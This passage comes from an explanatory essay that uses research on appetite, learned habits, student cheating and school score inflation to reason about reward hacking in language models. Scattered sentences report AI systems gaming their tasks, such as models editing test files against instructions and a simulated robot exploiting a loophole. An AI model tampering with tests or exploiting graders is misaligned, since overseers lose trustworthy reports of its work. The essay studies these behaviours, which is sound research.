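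The review concludes that diet affects the taste of salt more reliably than it affects sweetness. Over several months adults can come to want much less salt in their food, but nobody has yet shown that they come to like sweetness less in general. So we can't tell how easily an appetite will change just from knowing that it is innate. Almost all of this evidence is from adults, and early childhood may be different.

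### Suppression without removal

A drug can reduce eating while it is in the body without removing the underlying drive. Semaglutide, sold for weight loss, imitates a gut hormone that reduces hunger. In STEP 1, a large trial, adults who had obesity, or who were overweight and had a related illness, took weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for 68 weeks. All of them also received counselling on diet and exercise. The injections and counselling then stopped.

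Wilding, Batterham and colleagues (2022), in *Weight regain and cardiometabolic effects after withdrawal of semaglutide*, followed 327 of these people for another year. Those who had taken semaglutide had lost an average of 17.3% of their body weight by the end of treatment. A year later they had regained 11.6 percentage points, about two-thirds of the loss. The placebo group had lost an average of 2.0% and regained almost all of it.

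Since the counselling stopped at the same time as the drug, this follow-up can't show which had been keeping weight down. An earlier trial, STEP 4, separated them by continuing the counselling for everyone. *Weight Regain After Liraglutide, Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Interruption* (2025) gives its results. After 20 weeks on semaglutide, participants had lost an average of 10.6% of their weight. The researchers then randomly switched some of them to a placebo. Over the next 48 weeks, people still on the drug lost a further 7.9% while those on the placebo gained 6.9%, so stopping the drug was evidently enough to cause regain.

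These trials measured weight, not appetite. Weight loss also sets off biological changes that push weight back up, so regain could partly reflect a stronger appetite than the person had before treatment. Wilding and colleagues also found that 48% of the semaglutide participants who attended the final visit were still at least 5% below their starting weight. But the general pattern fits a drive that the drug suppressed rather than removed. An instruction that stops a model from tampering with tests might have a similar effect, if the tampering returns whenever someone leaves the instruction out.

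### Learned habits also come back

Habits that animals learn in a laboratory can also come back, so this regain, or the dieters' return to sugar, does not by itself show that something is innate. Researchers use the word extinction for the decline of a learned behaviour after it stops being rewarded, and for the decline of an animal's fear of a signal after the signal stops predicting something unpleasant, such as a shock.

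One influential theory, the Rescorla–Wagner model, treats extinction as unlearning. In simplified form, each trial changes the strength V of an association by

$$\Delta V = \alpha(\lambda - V)$$

where α is the speed of learning and λ is the strength that the outcome can support. When the outcome no longer comes, λ is 0. If α is 0.2, an association with a strength of 1 falls to 0.8 after one trial, 0.64 after two and about 0.11 after ten. Given enough trials, the animal should be almost the same as one that had never learned the association.

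Experiments have shown that this is wrong. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes several ways in which an apparently extinguished response can return. Sometimes it returns just because time has passed, which is called spontaneous recovery. In an example from *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, rats learned to fear a signal and then went through extinction. Different groups waited between 0 and 14 days before a test, and those that waited longer showed more fear. A response can also return after the animal encounters the original shock or food again without the signal.

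The most relevant case for a model that moves to new tasks is renewal, in which the response returns because the surroundings change. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, has studied renewal by moving rats between boxes that look, smell and feel different. A rat might learn to press a lever in one box, stop in a second box when pressing no longer brings a reward, and start again when it returns to the first. Bouton's explanation is that the rat retains what it first learned but has also learned to hold back in the second box.

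An extinguished response can return outside the setting where it was learned. *Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning* lists experiments in which the response returned in a third setting, and others in which training and extinction happened in one setting and the response returned in another. Researchers have found renewal in humans, rodents and pigeons, with both rewards and unpleasant events, according to *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* (2025).

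Learned habits can also return in new settings, which weakens the earlier prediction that hacking which returns in unfamiliar tasks after retraining points towards an appetite. Habit could also explain why the dieters' sugar intake rises again. When a trial ends, people go back to their old ways of shopping and cooking, which could bring back their sugar intake even if an inborn liking played no part.

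How a behaviour began and how it later changes are more informative than whether it persists. Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the salt lever without ever having benefited from doing so, which extinction and renewal can't explain. Renewed habits tend to fade again if they still go unrewarded. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* (2026), rats that returned to their original training setting briefly resumed something like their old pattern of lever pressing, which then broke up. The Brelands' pigs, by contrast, rooted more each week, although rooting lost them food. If hacking returned in a retrained model, it would therefore be worth continuing the training with sound tests in the new setting, to see whether the hacking fades again or keeps growing.

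## How students come to chase grades

Students can't want an A until they have learned what one is, whereas a baby can like sugar without being taught. The student comparison therefore needs an explanation of how people start working for marks. The simplest explanation is that students notice what a marking scheme rewards and adjust what they do. If that is all that happens, a teacher can change their behaviour by changing the scheme.

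### Studying and copying under a marking scheme

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) describes mathematically how a marking scheme influences a student who wants the highest possible grade. The student divides limited effort between activities such as studying and copying, each of which raises one or more scores. The teacher sees only the scores, and so can't reward studying directly.

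Suppose a course has an exam and homework. An hour of study adds 2 points to both scores, since understanding the material helps with both. An hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score and nothing to the exam. If the exam has weight w in the final grade and the homework has weight 1 − w, an hour of each activity adds

$$\text{study: } 2w + 2(1-w) = 2 \qquad\qquad \text{copying: } 3(1-w)$$

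An hour of studying raises a student's grade more than an hour of copying only if the exam counts for more than a third of it. If the exam counts for 20%, an hour of copying adds 2.4 points, which is more than studying would add, so a student who wants the highest grade will copy. If it counts for 50%, copying adds 1.5 points, which is less than studying would add, so the same student, with the same aim, will study.

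In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, the student can also cheat on the exam, again at 3 points an hour. An hour of cheating adds 3w to the grade, where w is the exam's weight, so it beats studying if w is more than two thirds. Studying is therefore the best choice only if the teacher keeps the exam's weight between one third and two thirds. It is the slower way to raise either score, but each hour of studying raises both.

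If cheating is easy enough, no weighting works. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 5 points to either score. Five hours of study add 10 points to both. Two hours of cheating on the exam and two hours of copying homework achieve the same and leave an hour to spare. The general condition for studying to win is

$$\frac{s_E}{c_E} + \frac{s_H}{c_H} \geq 1$$

where s is what an hour of study adds to a score, c is what an hour of cheating adds, and E and H stand for the exam and the homework. With cheating at 3 points the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or 4/3. With cheating at 5 points it is 4/5. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when the sum is at least 1, the teacher can find weights that make it best to spend all one's effort on studying, even if each extra hour adds less than the one before. When the sum is below 1, no scheme that gives better grades for better scores can do it.

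A developer whose model can rewrite its tests faces the same limit. If one easy edit makes every test pass, weighting some tests more than others won't help, so the developer has to stop the edit from working.

Students don't always know the marking scheme this well. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to people who may not fully understand the scoring rule or how their efforts affect their scores, and who aim for a good chance of passing instead of the highest score. Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that keeping the rule secret would prevent gaming for long, because people can infer a rule from the decisions it produces, and those who know how the system works gain an advantage.

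The model also assumes that the student calculates perfectly and cares only about the grade. She has no fear of being caught, no guilt and no interest in the subject. The model therefore shows how a marking scheme directs grade-chasing, but doesn't explain why students want marks so much. It also leaves out habit, so the student stops copying as soon as the teacher raises the exam's weight from 20% to 50%.

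In *Making the Grade* (1968), the sociologists Howard Becker, Blanche Geer and Everett Hughes drew on fieldwork with undergraduates at the University of Kansas to explain why students want good grades. The students treated grades as the main thing of value in their academic lives, an outlook the book calls the grade point average perspective. They had good reason to, since the university used grades to decide other things, including whether a student could stay. They tried to find out what each instructor wanted and spent their effort accordingly, and some saw a conflict between this and learning what interested them.

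On this account, students chase grades because the institution gives them little choice, and they would behave differently under other rules. Fieldwork can show how students reason about their situation, but Becker and his colleagues had no similar university without grades to compare with Kansas.

### Strategic study, loopholes and cheating

The students in Kansas who asked what an exam would cover weren't being dishonest. People who write about grade-chasing often fail to distinguish their behaviour from two others that differ from it in important ways.

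Strategic study means learning real material but choosing it by what will count toward the grade. A student who skips a chapter because it won't be on the exam is studying strategically. She knows less about that chapter than her teacher would like, but her answers on the other chapters still reflect what she understands.

A student exploits a loophole when she raises her mark without the learning it is meant to measure and without breaking a rule. For example, she might pick the longest option on a multiple-choice test because she has noticed that it is usually right. Cheating means breaking a rule, usually in secret, such as by copying a neighbour's answers.

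In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the teacher divides effort into wanted and unwanted. Their examples of unwanted effort include learning tricks that suit only one test's format, as well as cheating. They also quote a finer classification from Daniel Koretz's book *Measuring Up*, which lists seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of high-stakes testing want to see three of them: working harder, working more effectively and teaching more. The others are reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating.

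The distinction affects what a teacher should do. Better supervision can deter copying, but a student who picks the longest option has nothing to hide, so only a better test will stop her. A teacher who wants students to read the skipped chapter has to put it on the exam, or at least make them think it might appear.

AI systems show similar differences. The simulated robot that turned over its Lego block had found a loophole, since nobody had told it not to turn the block over. Some of the models that Zhong and colleagues tested edited a test file against instructions, which is closer to cheating. Even if both count as reward hacking, an explicit prohibition may affect them differently.

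Most of the studies below measure cheating or students' stated goals. They provide little evidence about the use of loopholes, which leaves fewer traces than copying answers and which students may not see as something to admit.

### Paying students for their scores

Teachers can rarely withdraw grades from only some students, but researchers can add a further reward to some students' exams. *Cheating and Incentives* (Martinelli, Parker and colleagues, 2018) used data from Aligning Learning Incentives (ALI), an experiment in Mexican high schools that paid for improvement in mathematics. Payment required a student to move up at least one level from the previous year, for example from Basic to Proficient.

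In some schools the money went to the students and in others to their teachers. A third group of schools divided it among students, teachers and administrators, in the hope that everyone would work towards the same end. State staff supervised the exams, so teachers had little opportunity to help their students cheat. (Teachers elsewhere have sometimes altered scores themselves.)

To detect copying, the researchers looked for pairs of students whose answers were suspiciously alike. Some pairs will match closely by chance, or because both students know the same things and make the same common mistakes. They estimated how often this happens by comparing students in different classrooms, who could hardly have copied from each other. They then looked for closer matches among pairs who sat the exam in the same room.

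The American Economic Association's *Learning to cheat* (2018), a summary of the study, gives the share of students who cheated:

| Who received money | Share of students cheating |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5–7.5% |
| Teachers only | Similar to schools where nobody received money |
| Students only | 11% in the first year, about 27% in the second and 30% in the third |
| Students, teachers and administrators | Nearly the same as students only |

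Having the same teacher can't easily explain why the figures were so much higher where students received money. A teacher's mistake could lead a whole class to the same wrong answer without any copying, but this would affect classes in every group. If teaching to the test had made students' answers more alike, the effect should also have appeared in the schools that paid only the teachers, and it didn't.

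Paying for scores caused more cheating, provided the student received the money. This is some of the best evidence that a reward can produce cheating, because it doesn't rely on students admitting to it. The payments also led to some real learning, but students got roughly 65–72% of the money by cheating.

The increase in cheating after the first year is harder to interpret. In the first year students may not have known about the payments, or may not have believed that the money would come. After some of them were paid, cheating more than doubled. It would have risen in the same way whether students who copied, got paid and copied again were forming a habit or making the calculation in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, now with better information about what a high score was worth.

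Cheating also varied widely among students with the same financial incentive. In one school, the researchers found a classroom with no cheating and another where over 75% of the students had copied. Martinelli describes classrooms as little societies and says, "Incentives matter, but so does culture." Practical conditions could also affect how much students cheat, because they can only copy if a neighbour leaves her answers in view.

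Between 5% and 7.5% of students cheated even when nobody got any money, which Martinelli suspects is about normal for a high school. *Monitoring and Sanctioning Cheating at School* (2019) cites reports of extensive cheating in many other settings where little was at stake, and suggests that concern for reputation may be one reason. This would fit Byrnes's idea that students want marks because they want approval. But the reports come from a survey, and students can have other motives, such as avoiding work or helping a friend.

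### Learning from classmates

If classroom culture matters, students should cheat more when those around them do, and studies have often found this pattern. In one that Carrell and colleagues discuss, believing that others were cheating was the strongest influence on whether a student cheated. But the pattern alone doesn't show that students influence each other. Two friends who both copy may have encouraged each other, or they may have become friends because neither minded copying.

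Carrell, Malmstrom and West (2008), in *Peer Effects in Academic Cheating*, tried to get around these problems using surveys from 2,060 graduates of the US Army, Navy and Air Force academies, from the classes of 1959 to 2002. About 17% admitted to cheating at the academy and 53% to cheating in high school. All three academies taught their students an honour code and could expel anyone who broke it.

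The high-school cheating happened before the students met, so they can't have caused their classmates' earlier cheating. Carrell and colleagues could therefore test whether a student in a class with many high-school cheaters was more likely to cheat at the academy than a student with the same history in a class with fewer. They also adjusted for differences between the academies and for trends over time.

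With these adjustments, each additional student admitted who had cheated in high school led to about 0.33 more cheaters at the academy, or roughly one for every three admitted. Of the 0.33, 0.13 comes from that student's own greater tendency to cheat and 0.20 from the effect on everyone else. With fewer adjustments, the estimate rises to 0.47.

In a separate calculation, the researchers estimated how far people who cheated at the academy influenced those around them at the time. One more cheater led directly to 0.61–0.75 others. Those others could influence more people in turn, so that if the direct effect is a, the total approaches

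$$1 + a + a^2 + a^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-a}$$

which is about 2.6 at the lower estimate and 3.9 at the higher one. Carrell and colleagues summarise this as a multiplier of about three and treat it as an upper limit, since it assumes that the influence keeps spreading indefinitely. The calculation also assumes that classmates' high-school records matter only because they lead those classmates to cheat at the academy.

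Classmates' influence was strongest among students who were doing badly. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a class who had cheated frequently in high school raised the chance of cheating by about 6 points for students in the bottom quarter of the graduation ranking, but by very little for those in the top quarter. Overall, 23% of the bottom quarter admitted cheating, compared with 13% of the top quarter. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model would predict a similar pattern if an hour of study gains a weaker student fewer points. But the causation could partly run the other way, because cheating might do less for a student's final ranking than studying would have done.

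All these figures rely on people's own reports, sometimes decades after the events. The survey went only to graduates, and only 42% of those who received it returned it. Carrell and colleagues compared the answers with formal honour cases at one academy and found that the two rose and fell together, with roughly one case for every three admitted cheaters. This supports the trends in the survey answers, but people willing to admit cheating at an academy may also be more willing to admit cheating in high school, which would exaggerate the link between high school and academy cheating.

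Students' choice of academy may also have skewed the results. In the earliest classes, students who had cheated in high school tended to end up together, possibly because similar people chose the same academy. This pattern was less clear in later classes, and the main results were broadly similar when the researchers used only those classes.

How the influence works is less certain. Carrell and colleagues think students become more tolerant of cheating as it spreads. At the two academies with less cheating, students who suspected someone of cheating were more likely to report it and less likely to ignore it. But students there may cheat less simply because they expect others to report them. The survey can't separate a change in what students think is acceptable from a change in the risk of being reported.

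A student who has never gained from cheating can still start, perhaps because she has seen others gain from it or merely noticed that nobody objects. This complicates the earlier prediction that such a student will cheat little. A language model can also learn to cheat from examples, through pretraining or fine-tuning. So a developer who finds hacking in a model that was never rewarded for it can't conclude that the model has something like an innate appetite without also checking what it learned to imitate.

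### What expecting a grade does

Cash and dishonest classmates are additions to ordinary school life, so researchers who want to isolate the effect of grades have to compare students who expect a grade with students who don't.

Pulfrey, Buchs and Butera (2011), in *Why Grades Engender Performance-Avoidance Goals*, did this in Swiss professional schools, which are similar to technical colleges. In their first experiment, 115 students in eight classes were about to do an English listening exercise. Teachers told four classes, chosen at random, that the exercise would count towards their semester grade and told the other four that it wouldn't. Just before the exercise, the students rated statements about their goals on a scale from 1 to 7.

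Expecting a grade made students care more about not doing badly, which they rated at 5.27 on average, compared with 4.62 among students who didn't expect one. It didn't make them keener to do better than other people, which both groups rated at about 3.

The students who expected no grade might have been more relaxed because they expected no assessment of any kind. In a second experiment, with 122 students, the researchers therefore promised some classes a grade, some a written comment and some both. Students who expected a grade again cared more about not doing badly, even if they were also going to get a comment. The researchers found the same in a third experiment, along with a possible reason. Students who had worked for a grade felt less that they were acting from their own interests or values, and the less they felt this, the more concerned they were about doing badly in a later task.

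That last result is the closest these experiments come to showing a lasting effect of grading. But the researchers controlled only who expected a grade, not how free each student felt, so this part of the explanation is correlational. The goals were also self-reported, and the scale for avoiding failure had only two items after the researchers dropped a third that didn't fit with the others. Nobody measured whether the more anxious students studied differently or cheated more.

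Pulfrey and colleagues think grades have this effect because students depend on them but have limited control over them. They cite research in which most college students saw grades as a particularly powerful reward or punishment that affected their future as well as how they felt that day. A student who sees grades this way has a reason to avoid hard tasks and take permitted shortcuts, but also a reason to fear the disgrace of being caught cheating. It isn't obvious which reason would matter more, so we can't infer a rise in cheating from a rise in worry.

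In a 1988 experiment by Butler, which Pulfrey and colleagues describe, fifth and sixth graders received a grade, a comment or both. Those who received a grade, with or without a comment, later performed worse and were less motivated than those who received only a comment. This was true of both the strongest and the weakest quarter of students.

The wider evidence is more mixed. *A meta-analysis on the impact of grades and comments on academic motivation* (Koenka, Linnenbrink-Garcia and colleagues, 2021) combined studies from elementary and secondary schools. Grades improved achievement but reduced motivation compared with no feedback on performance. They led to lower achievement and generally poorer motivation than written comments did, although the effects depended on the kind of motivation. Replacing grades with comments may therefore improve both achievement and motivation, but students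 may learn less if a school removes grades without providing other feedback.

Grades don't always reduce motivation. Ohio State University describes a study by Koenka of a high-stakes test, in which grades with written comments motivated students more than no feedback did. Pulfrey, Darnon and Butera call the use of grades to motivate students an unresolved controversy in *Autonomy and Task Performance*. These findings concern how students feel about their work and how well they do it, and a student can lose interest in a subject without trying to game the exam.

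### Do grades create the habit?

Expecting a grade can make students more anxious to avoid failure, and paying students for scores can make them copy more. These results support parts of an explanation in which grades make students anxious, anxious students take shortcuts, and taking shortcuts becomes a habit. But none of these studies followed the same students from expecting a grade to cheating for one, and then into a situation where cheating no longer brought any benefit.

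Without that last step, it is hard to show that a student has acquired a disposition. The Mexican students copied on exams that paid them, which is what anyone would do who wanted the money and thought copying was worth the risk. If researchers had ended the payments and given the same students another exam, continued copying at 30% would have suggested a habit. A quick return to the rate in the unpaid schools would have suggested a calculation. (Whether students keep chasing grades when the incentives change is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

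The academy survey comes closer, because its respondents had moved from one institution to another. Those who had cheated often in high school were about 19 percentage points more likely to cheat at the academy than those who never had, and occasional cheaters were about 8 points more likely. This pattern could arise because cheating becomes easier with practice, or because some people were more willing to cheat all along, at both institutions. The second explanation fits Byrnes's view that innate drives explain much of the difference between people, but that willingness could also come from upbringing.

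These studies also have no obvious comparison group of students who grew up without grades. Nearly all the participants had spent years in schools that gave marks, including the Mexican students who copied without being paid, so we can't infer from their copying whether students would cheat in a world without grades. The studies support a narrower claim that, among students who already care about scores, a larger reward for a score leads more of them to cheat. The size of the increase depends on their classmates and on how easily they can do the work honestly.

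Researchers could test the broader claim more directly on language models than on children, because they can start from identical copies of a model. They can train one copy with a grader that rewards hacks and another with a grader that doesn't, then give both the same new tasks.

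## How schools raise scores without raising learning

When a school teaches to the test, its staff are the ones responding to a reward, because the results can affect their pay, reputation and jobs. They decide what to teach, how to prepare pupils and sometimes how to mark the answers.

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the number, and the more its use distorts the activity it measures. This is now called Campbell's law. A head teacher might corrupt test scores by altering pupils' answers, or leave the answers honest but distort the teaching by cancelling music lessons to make room for test practice.

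### Why a bonus can make teaching worse

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses a dispute over teachers' pay to introduce a theory of incentives for jobs with several parts. Supporters of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to teach only the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking.

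In a simplified version of the model, a teacher spends t₁ hours on tested skills and t₂ hours on untested ones. She chooses the hours that maximise

$$\beta + \alpha t_1 - C(t_1 + t_2)$$

where β is her fixed salary, α is the bonus she can expect from an hour spent on tested skills, and C is what the work costs her in effort. An hour of either activity costs her the same, but only an hour on tested skills earns a bonus. If α is above zero, even slightly, she does best by spending all her time on the test.

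Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary is content to work 40 hours a week, split equally between tested and untested skills. The school adds a bonus for test scores, and she now works 50 hours, all on tested skills. The school has gained 30 hours of teaching on tested skills and lost 20 hours on untested ones. If it values the untested skills highly enough, it was better off without the bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when part of the work is easy to measure. The case for rewarding that part weakens as the rest gets harder to measure. No score goes up when a teacher encourages curiosity, so changing the weights on the scores can't help here, though it sometimes worked for Kleinberg and Raghavan's teacher.

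Real teachers usually care about their pupils and won't drop everything else for a small bonus, so the model's prediction is exaggerated. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work between teachers. One could teach the skills that are easy to measure, with a strong incentive, and another could teach higher-order thinking, with a weaker incentive or none.

### A score of 100 for knowing 40 topics

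Score inflation is a rise in test scores larger than the rise in learning, and it can happen without cheating. Suppose a subject has 100 topics, the test always covers the same 20, and there is time to teach 40. A teacher who doesn't know what is on the test and chooses topics evenly from the whole subject will cover about 8 of the tested 20. If her pupils learn everything she teaches, they will score about 40%, which is accurate because they know 40 of the 100 topics.

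After a few years the teacher has noticed which 20 topics come up on the test. She teaches those first and uses the remaining time for 20 others. Her pupils now score 100%, but they still know only 40 topics. They would again score about 40% on a new test drawn from all 100 topics.

If the district replaced the old test with a new one on 20 fixed topics, chosen at random, scores would also fall to about 40%, then climb again as teachers worked out what was on it. A school district's records might therefore show a sudden drop whenever the test changes, followed by a recovery, while pupils' knowledge stays the same.

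A predictable test can still be useful. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear compares telling students what a test will cover to telling drivers where the police are. If there are too few police to deter speeding everywhere, announcing their locations at least makes drivers slow down in the places that matter most.

The example with 100 topics shows how this could work for pupils who choose how much to study. When they know which 20 topics the test covers, learning one of them adds 5 points. When the test might cover any of the 100, learning a topic adds 1 point on average. A pupil who finds the subject hard and won't learn a topic for less than 3 points learns 20 topics for the predictable test and none for the unpredictable one. A pupil who will learn a topic for half a point learns only 20 topics for the predictable test, but 40 for the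 unpredictable one, which is as many as there is time for. So a predictable test can inflate scores and still lead weak learners to learn more, while strong learners learn less.

### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, looked for score inflation in a large, poor urban district in the United States. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test that the researchers call Test C. It then switched to a similar test, Test B, and published each school's results. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools where teachers had been preparing pupils for Test B.

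The scores are grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is average for a child seven months into third grade, which is about when the district tested its pupils.

| Year and test | Mathematics score of the median school |
|---|---|
| 1986, Test C, in its last year of official use | 4.25 |
| 1987, Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990, Test B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990, Test C, given by the researchers | 3.8 |

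Scores fell by about half a school year when the test changed and had recovered by 1990, much as in the example. Part of the fall came from Test B's newer and tougher norms. Norms are the national results that publishers use to convert raw marks into grade equivalents. When Koretz and colleagues applied newer norms to Test C as well, its 1990 score fell to a grade equivalent of 3.7, about six months below the score on Test B. Among pupils who took both tests that year, the median mathematics score was at the 67th national percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C.

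Low effort on a test that didn't count is unlikely to explain the 16-point gap. The researchers gave some pupils another version of Test B, which also didn't count and had different questions of the same kind. The results were within two percentile points of the official ones, although practice on the official test a few weeks earlier could have hidden a small loss of effort. The close match also suggests that teachers hadn't merely drilled the exact questions on the official version.

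The reading results are less clear. The median school's score fell by eight months when the test changed and had barely recovered by 1990. That year, pupils did about as well on Test C as on Test B. The researchers had expected less inflation in reading, because earlier national data showed the same difference between the subjects.

These findings were preliminary and covered one grade in one district. Koretz and colleagues inferred from the scores that teachers were concentrating on material specific to Test B. A critique, *Source of Lake Wobegon*, objects that they named neither the district nor the tests. They had promised confidentiality to get access, and another district pulled out weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being recognised. The fall in Test C scores between 1986 and 1990 doesn't prove that pupils were learning less, since teachers had presumably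 prepared pupils for Test C in 1986 and inflated those scores too.

### Real gains and inflated ones

Researchers can also compare a state's own test with a national test that has no consequences for schools. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) makes this comparison for Kentucky, which rewarded or penalised schools according to their results on the state test. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-graders' reading scores on that test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, enough to lift an average pupil to roughly the 77th percentile of the earlier scores. Fourth-graders' reading scores on the national test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), hardly changed.

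In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Kentucky's teachers also attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to any improvement in knowledge or skills.

But Kentucky's fourth-graders did later improve on the federal reading test, scoring higher in 1998 than in 1994 (Hoff, 1999, *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*). Some people suspected that schools had produced the rise by excluding pupils with disabilities. A researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state test and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. This doesn't establish that the state's rewards caused the improvement, but it does mean that real learning can follow early score inflation.

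Chicago introduced stricter school accountability in 1996–97. Brian Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) found that reading and mathematics scores then rose sharply relative to both earlier trends in the city and other large midwestern districts. But younger pupils made no such gains on a state test that mattered less. Schools also put more pupils into special education and made more pupils repeat a year, and teachers spent less time on science and social studies.

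Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for cheating in Chicago's schools by searching the city's records for classrooms where scores jumped unexpectedly and pupils' answers formed suspicious patterns. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that small changes in incentives had a large effect on how often this happened.

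The same researchers then checked their method on new tests, as described in *Catching Cheating Teachers*. The city retested over 100 classrooms in spring 2002, and scores fell sharply in those the method had flagged for likely cheating. Classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains, as did randomly chosen classrooms. A large rise in scores can therefore be real, and a closely supervised retest can help show whether it is.

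These American studies compare schools that may differ in many ways besides their incentives. In Kenya, Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer ran a randomised trial (*Teacher Incentives*, 2010) in which teachers at 50 of 100 primary schools could win prizes based on their pupils' exam results. Pupils at those schools did better on the exams that counted towards the prizes but not on other exams. Their teachers attended no more often and set no more homework, but they held more test-preparation sessions, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict.

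A trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had a different result. *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), by Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman, reports that after two years of bonuses for teachers, pupils scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than those in comparison schools. They also did better in science and social studies, which earned no bonus. One likely reason is that the tests combined textbook-style questions with unfamiliar ones that required understanding, so drilling a few predictable items would not have been enough.

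### When New York changed who marked the exams

Pupils in New York's public high schools have to pass state exams called Regents to graduate. Teachers at each pupil's own school used to mark them, on a scale from 0 to 100, and a pass was usually 65. One extra mark on an English essay could turn a 63 into a 67. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, plotted the scores of New York City's pupils from 2004 to 2010. Far more scores were at or just above the pass mark than a smooth curve would predict, and far fewer were just below it. By estimating the curve without this jump, they concluded that teachers had raised about 44% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, or about 6% of all the exams.

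Newspapers reported the pattern in early 2011, and that May the state banned schools from re-marking exams that had just missed passing. In 2012, some schools joined a trial in which teachers from other schools marked their exams at central sites. By June 2013 all the city's schools used central marking. The table gives the share of scores just below 65 that teachers raised.

| June exams | Schools that joined the 2012 trial | Other schools |
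|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the reforms | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, second marking banned | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, central marking in trial schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013, central marking everywhere | None detected | None detected |

The ban removed most of the manipulation, and central marking removed the rest. The effect of central marking alone is unknown because the ban was already in force when central marking began.

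Dee and colleagues think many teachers manipulated scores simply to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. Pressure on schools seems a poor explanation, because manipulation was more common in 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city governments began judging schools by these exams, than in 2008–2010. Schools with bad official ratings manipulated scores about as often as schools with good ones. In an experiment that offered some schools bonuses for better results, the schools without the offer manipulated slightly more scores.

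The Regents exams are weak evidence for a comparison that explains gaming by the gamer's own incentives, because a teacher who raises a mark out of kindness isn't seeking a reward for herself. In language model training, these teachers would correspond to a lenient grader, and the pupils to a model that benefits from the leniency without trying to. A raised score increased a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but reduced her chance of completing the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10 points. Dee and colleagues suggest that some pupils moved on without learning the basics.

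The practice persisted somewhat as a disposition would, and it was tied to particular teachers. Departments that kept the same staff from 2004–2006 to 2007–2009 and raised many scores in the first period generally did so again in the second. Where all the staff had changed, a department's record in the first period did almost nothing to predict its record in the second. Dee and colleagues had to infer the link to teachers from staff turnover, because their data don't identify who marked each exam.

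### When Indonesia moved its exams to computers

Teachers in New York may still have wanted to help after the manipulation ended, just as someone who stops eating sweets because there are none in the house may still like them. To distinguish a changed disposition from a missing opportunity, researchers would need a setting where the opportunity remained while the surroundings changed. Such a setting arose by accident in Indonesia.

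Indonesian pupils take a national exam at the end of ninth grade, and their results largely determine which senior secondary schools they can enter. Pupils copied from each other or bought answer sheets, and some teachers gave out answers or corrected scripts before sending them off. The government raised the number of different exam booklets in a room from two to five in 2011, and to 20 in 2013. In 2015 it began to calculate an integrity index for each school from suspicious patterns of answers. About a third of schools scored low enough that the education ministry considered it sufficient evidence of cheating.

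The government then moved the exam to computers over several years. A central server gave each pupil a different selection from 30,000 questions in each subject, and the computer marked the answers. *Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations* (Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024) compared schools that switched with schools still using paper. In the first year after a school switched, its average score fell by 6.3 points out of 100, or half a standard deviation.

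Exam scores fell much more at schools with low integrity scores than at other schools. Some pupils may have done worse because they weren't used to computers, but whether a school already had a computer lab made little difference to the fall. The computer-based results also agreed better with other information about schooling. Districts where more people could read had lower scores on the paper exams but higher scores on the computer exams.

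Schools that still used paper cheated less as other schools nearby switched to computers. For every 10-percentage-point rise in the share of a district's schools using computers, the integrity index of the remaining schools rose by about 1 point out of 100. Berkhout and colleagues suggest that cheating may have become less acceptable locally. But answer sheets may also have become harder to find, and the supervisors, who came from other schools, may have become stricter once their own pupils could no longer cheat. The opportunity to cheat probably shrank along with its acceptance, so even this evidence can't fully separate the two.

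Removing the opportunity to cheat didn't make pupils learn more, judging by the scores. An earlier version of the study, *From Cheating to Learning* (2020), reported that scores recovered within two years, which would have suggested that schools had replaced cheating with teaching. The 2024 article finds no recovery within three years, and researchers can't follow the scores any further because the government abolished the exam in 2020. In Indonesia, as in the example with 100 topics, a sound test measures how much pupils know without teaching them more.

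Computers haven't ended cheating in Indonesia either. *Organized cheating mars state university entrance exam* (The Jakarta Post, 2025) reports it on another computer-based exam, the one for university entrance. The head of the oversight committee blamed new technology that makes cheating harder to detect. A developer who closes one loophole in a training task may likewise find that the model exploits another.

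### AI laboratories in the school's place

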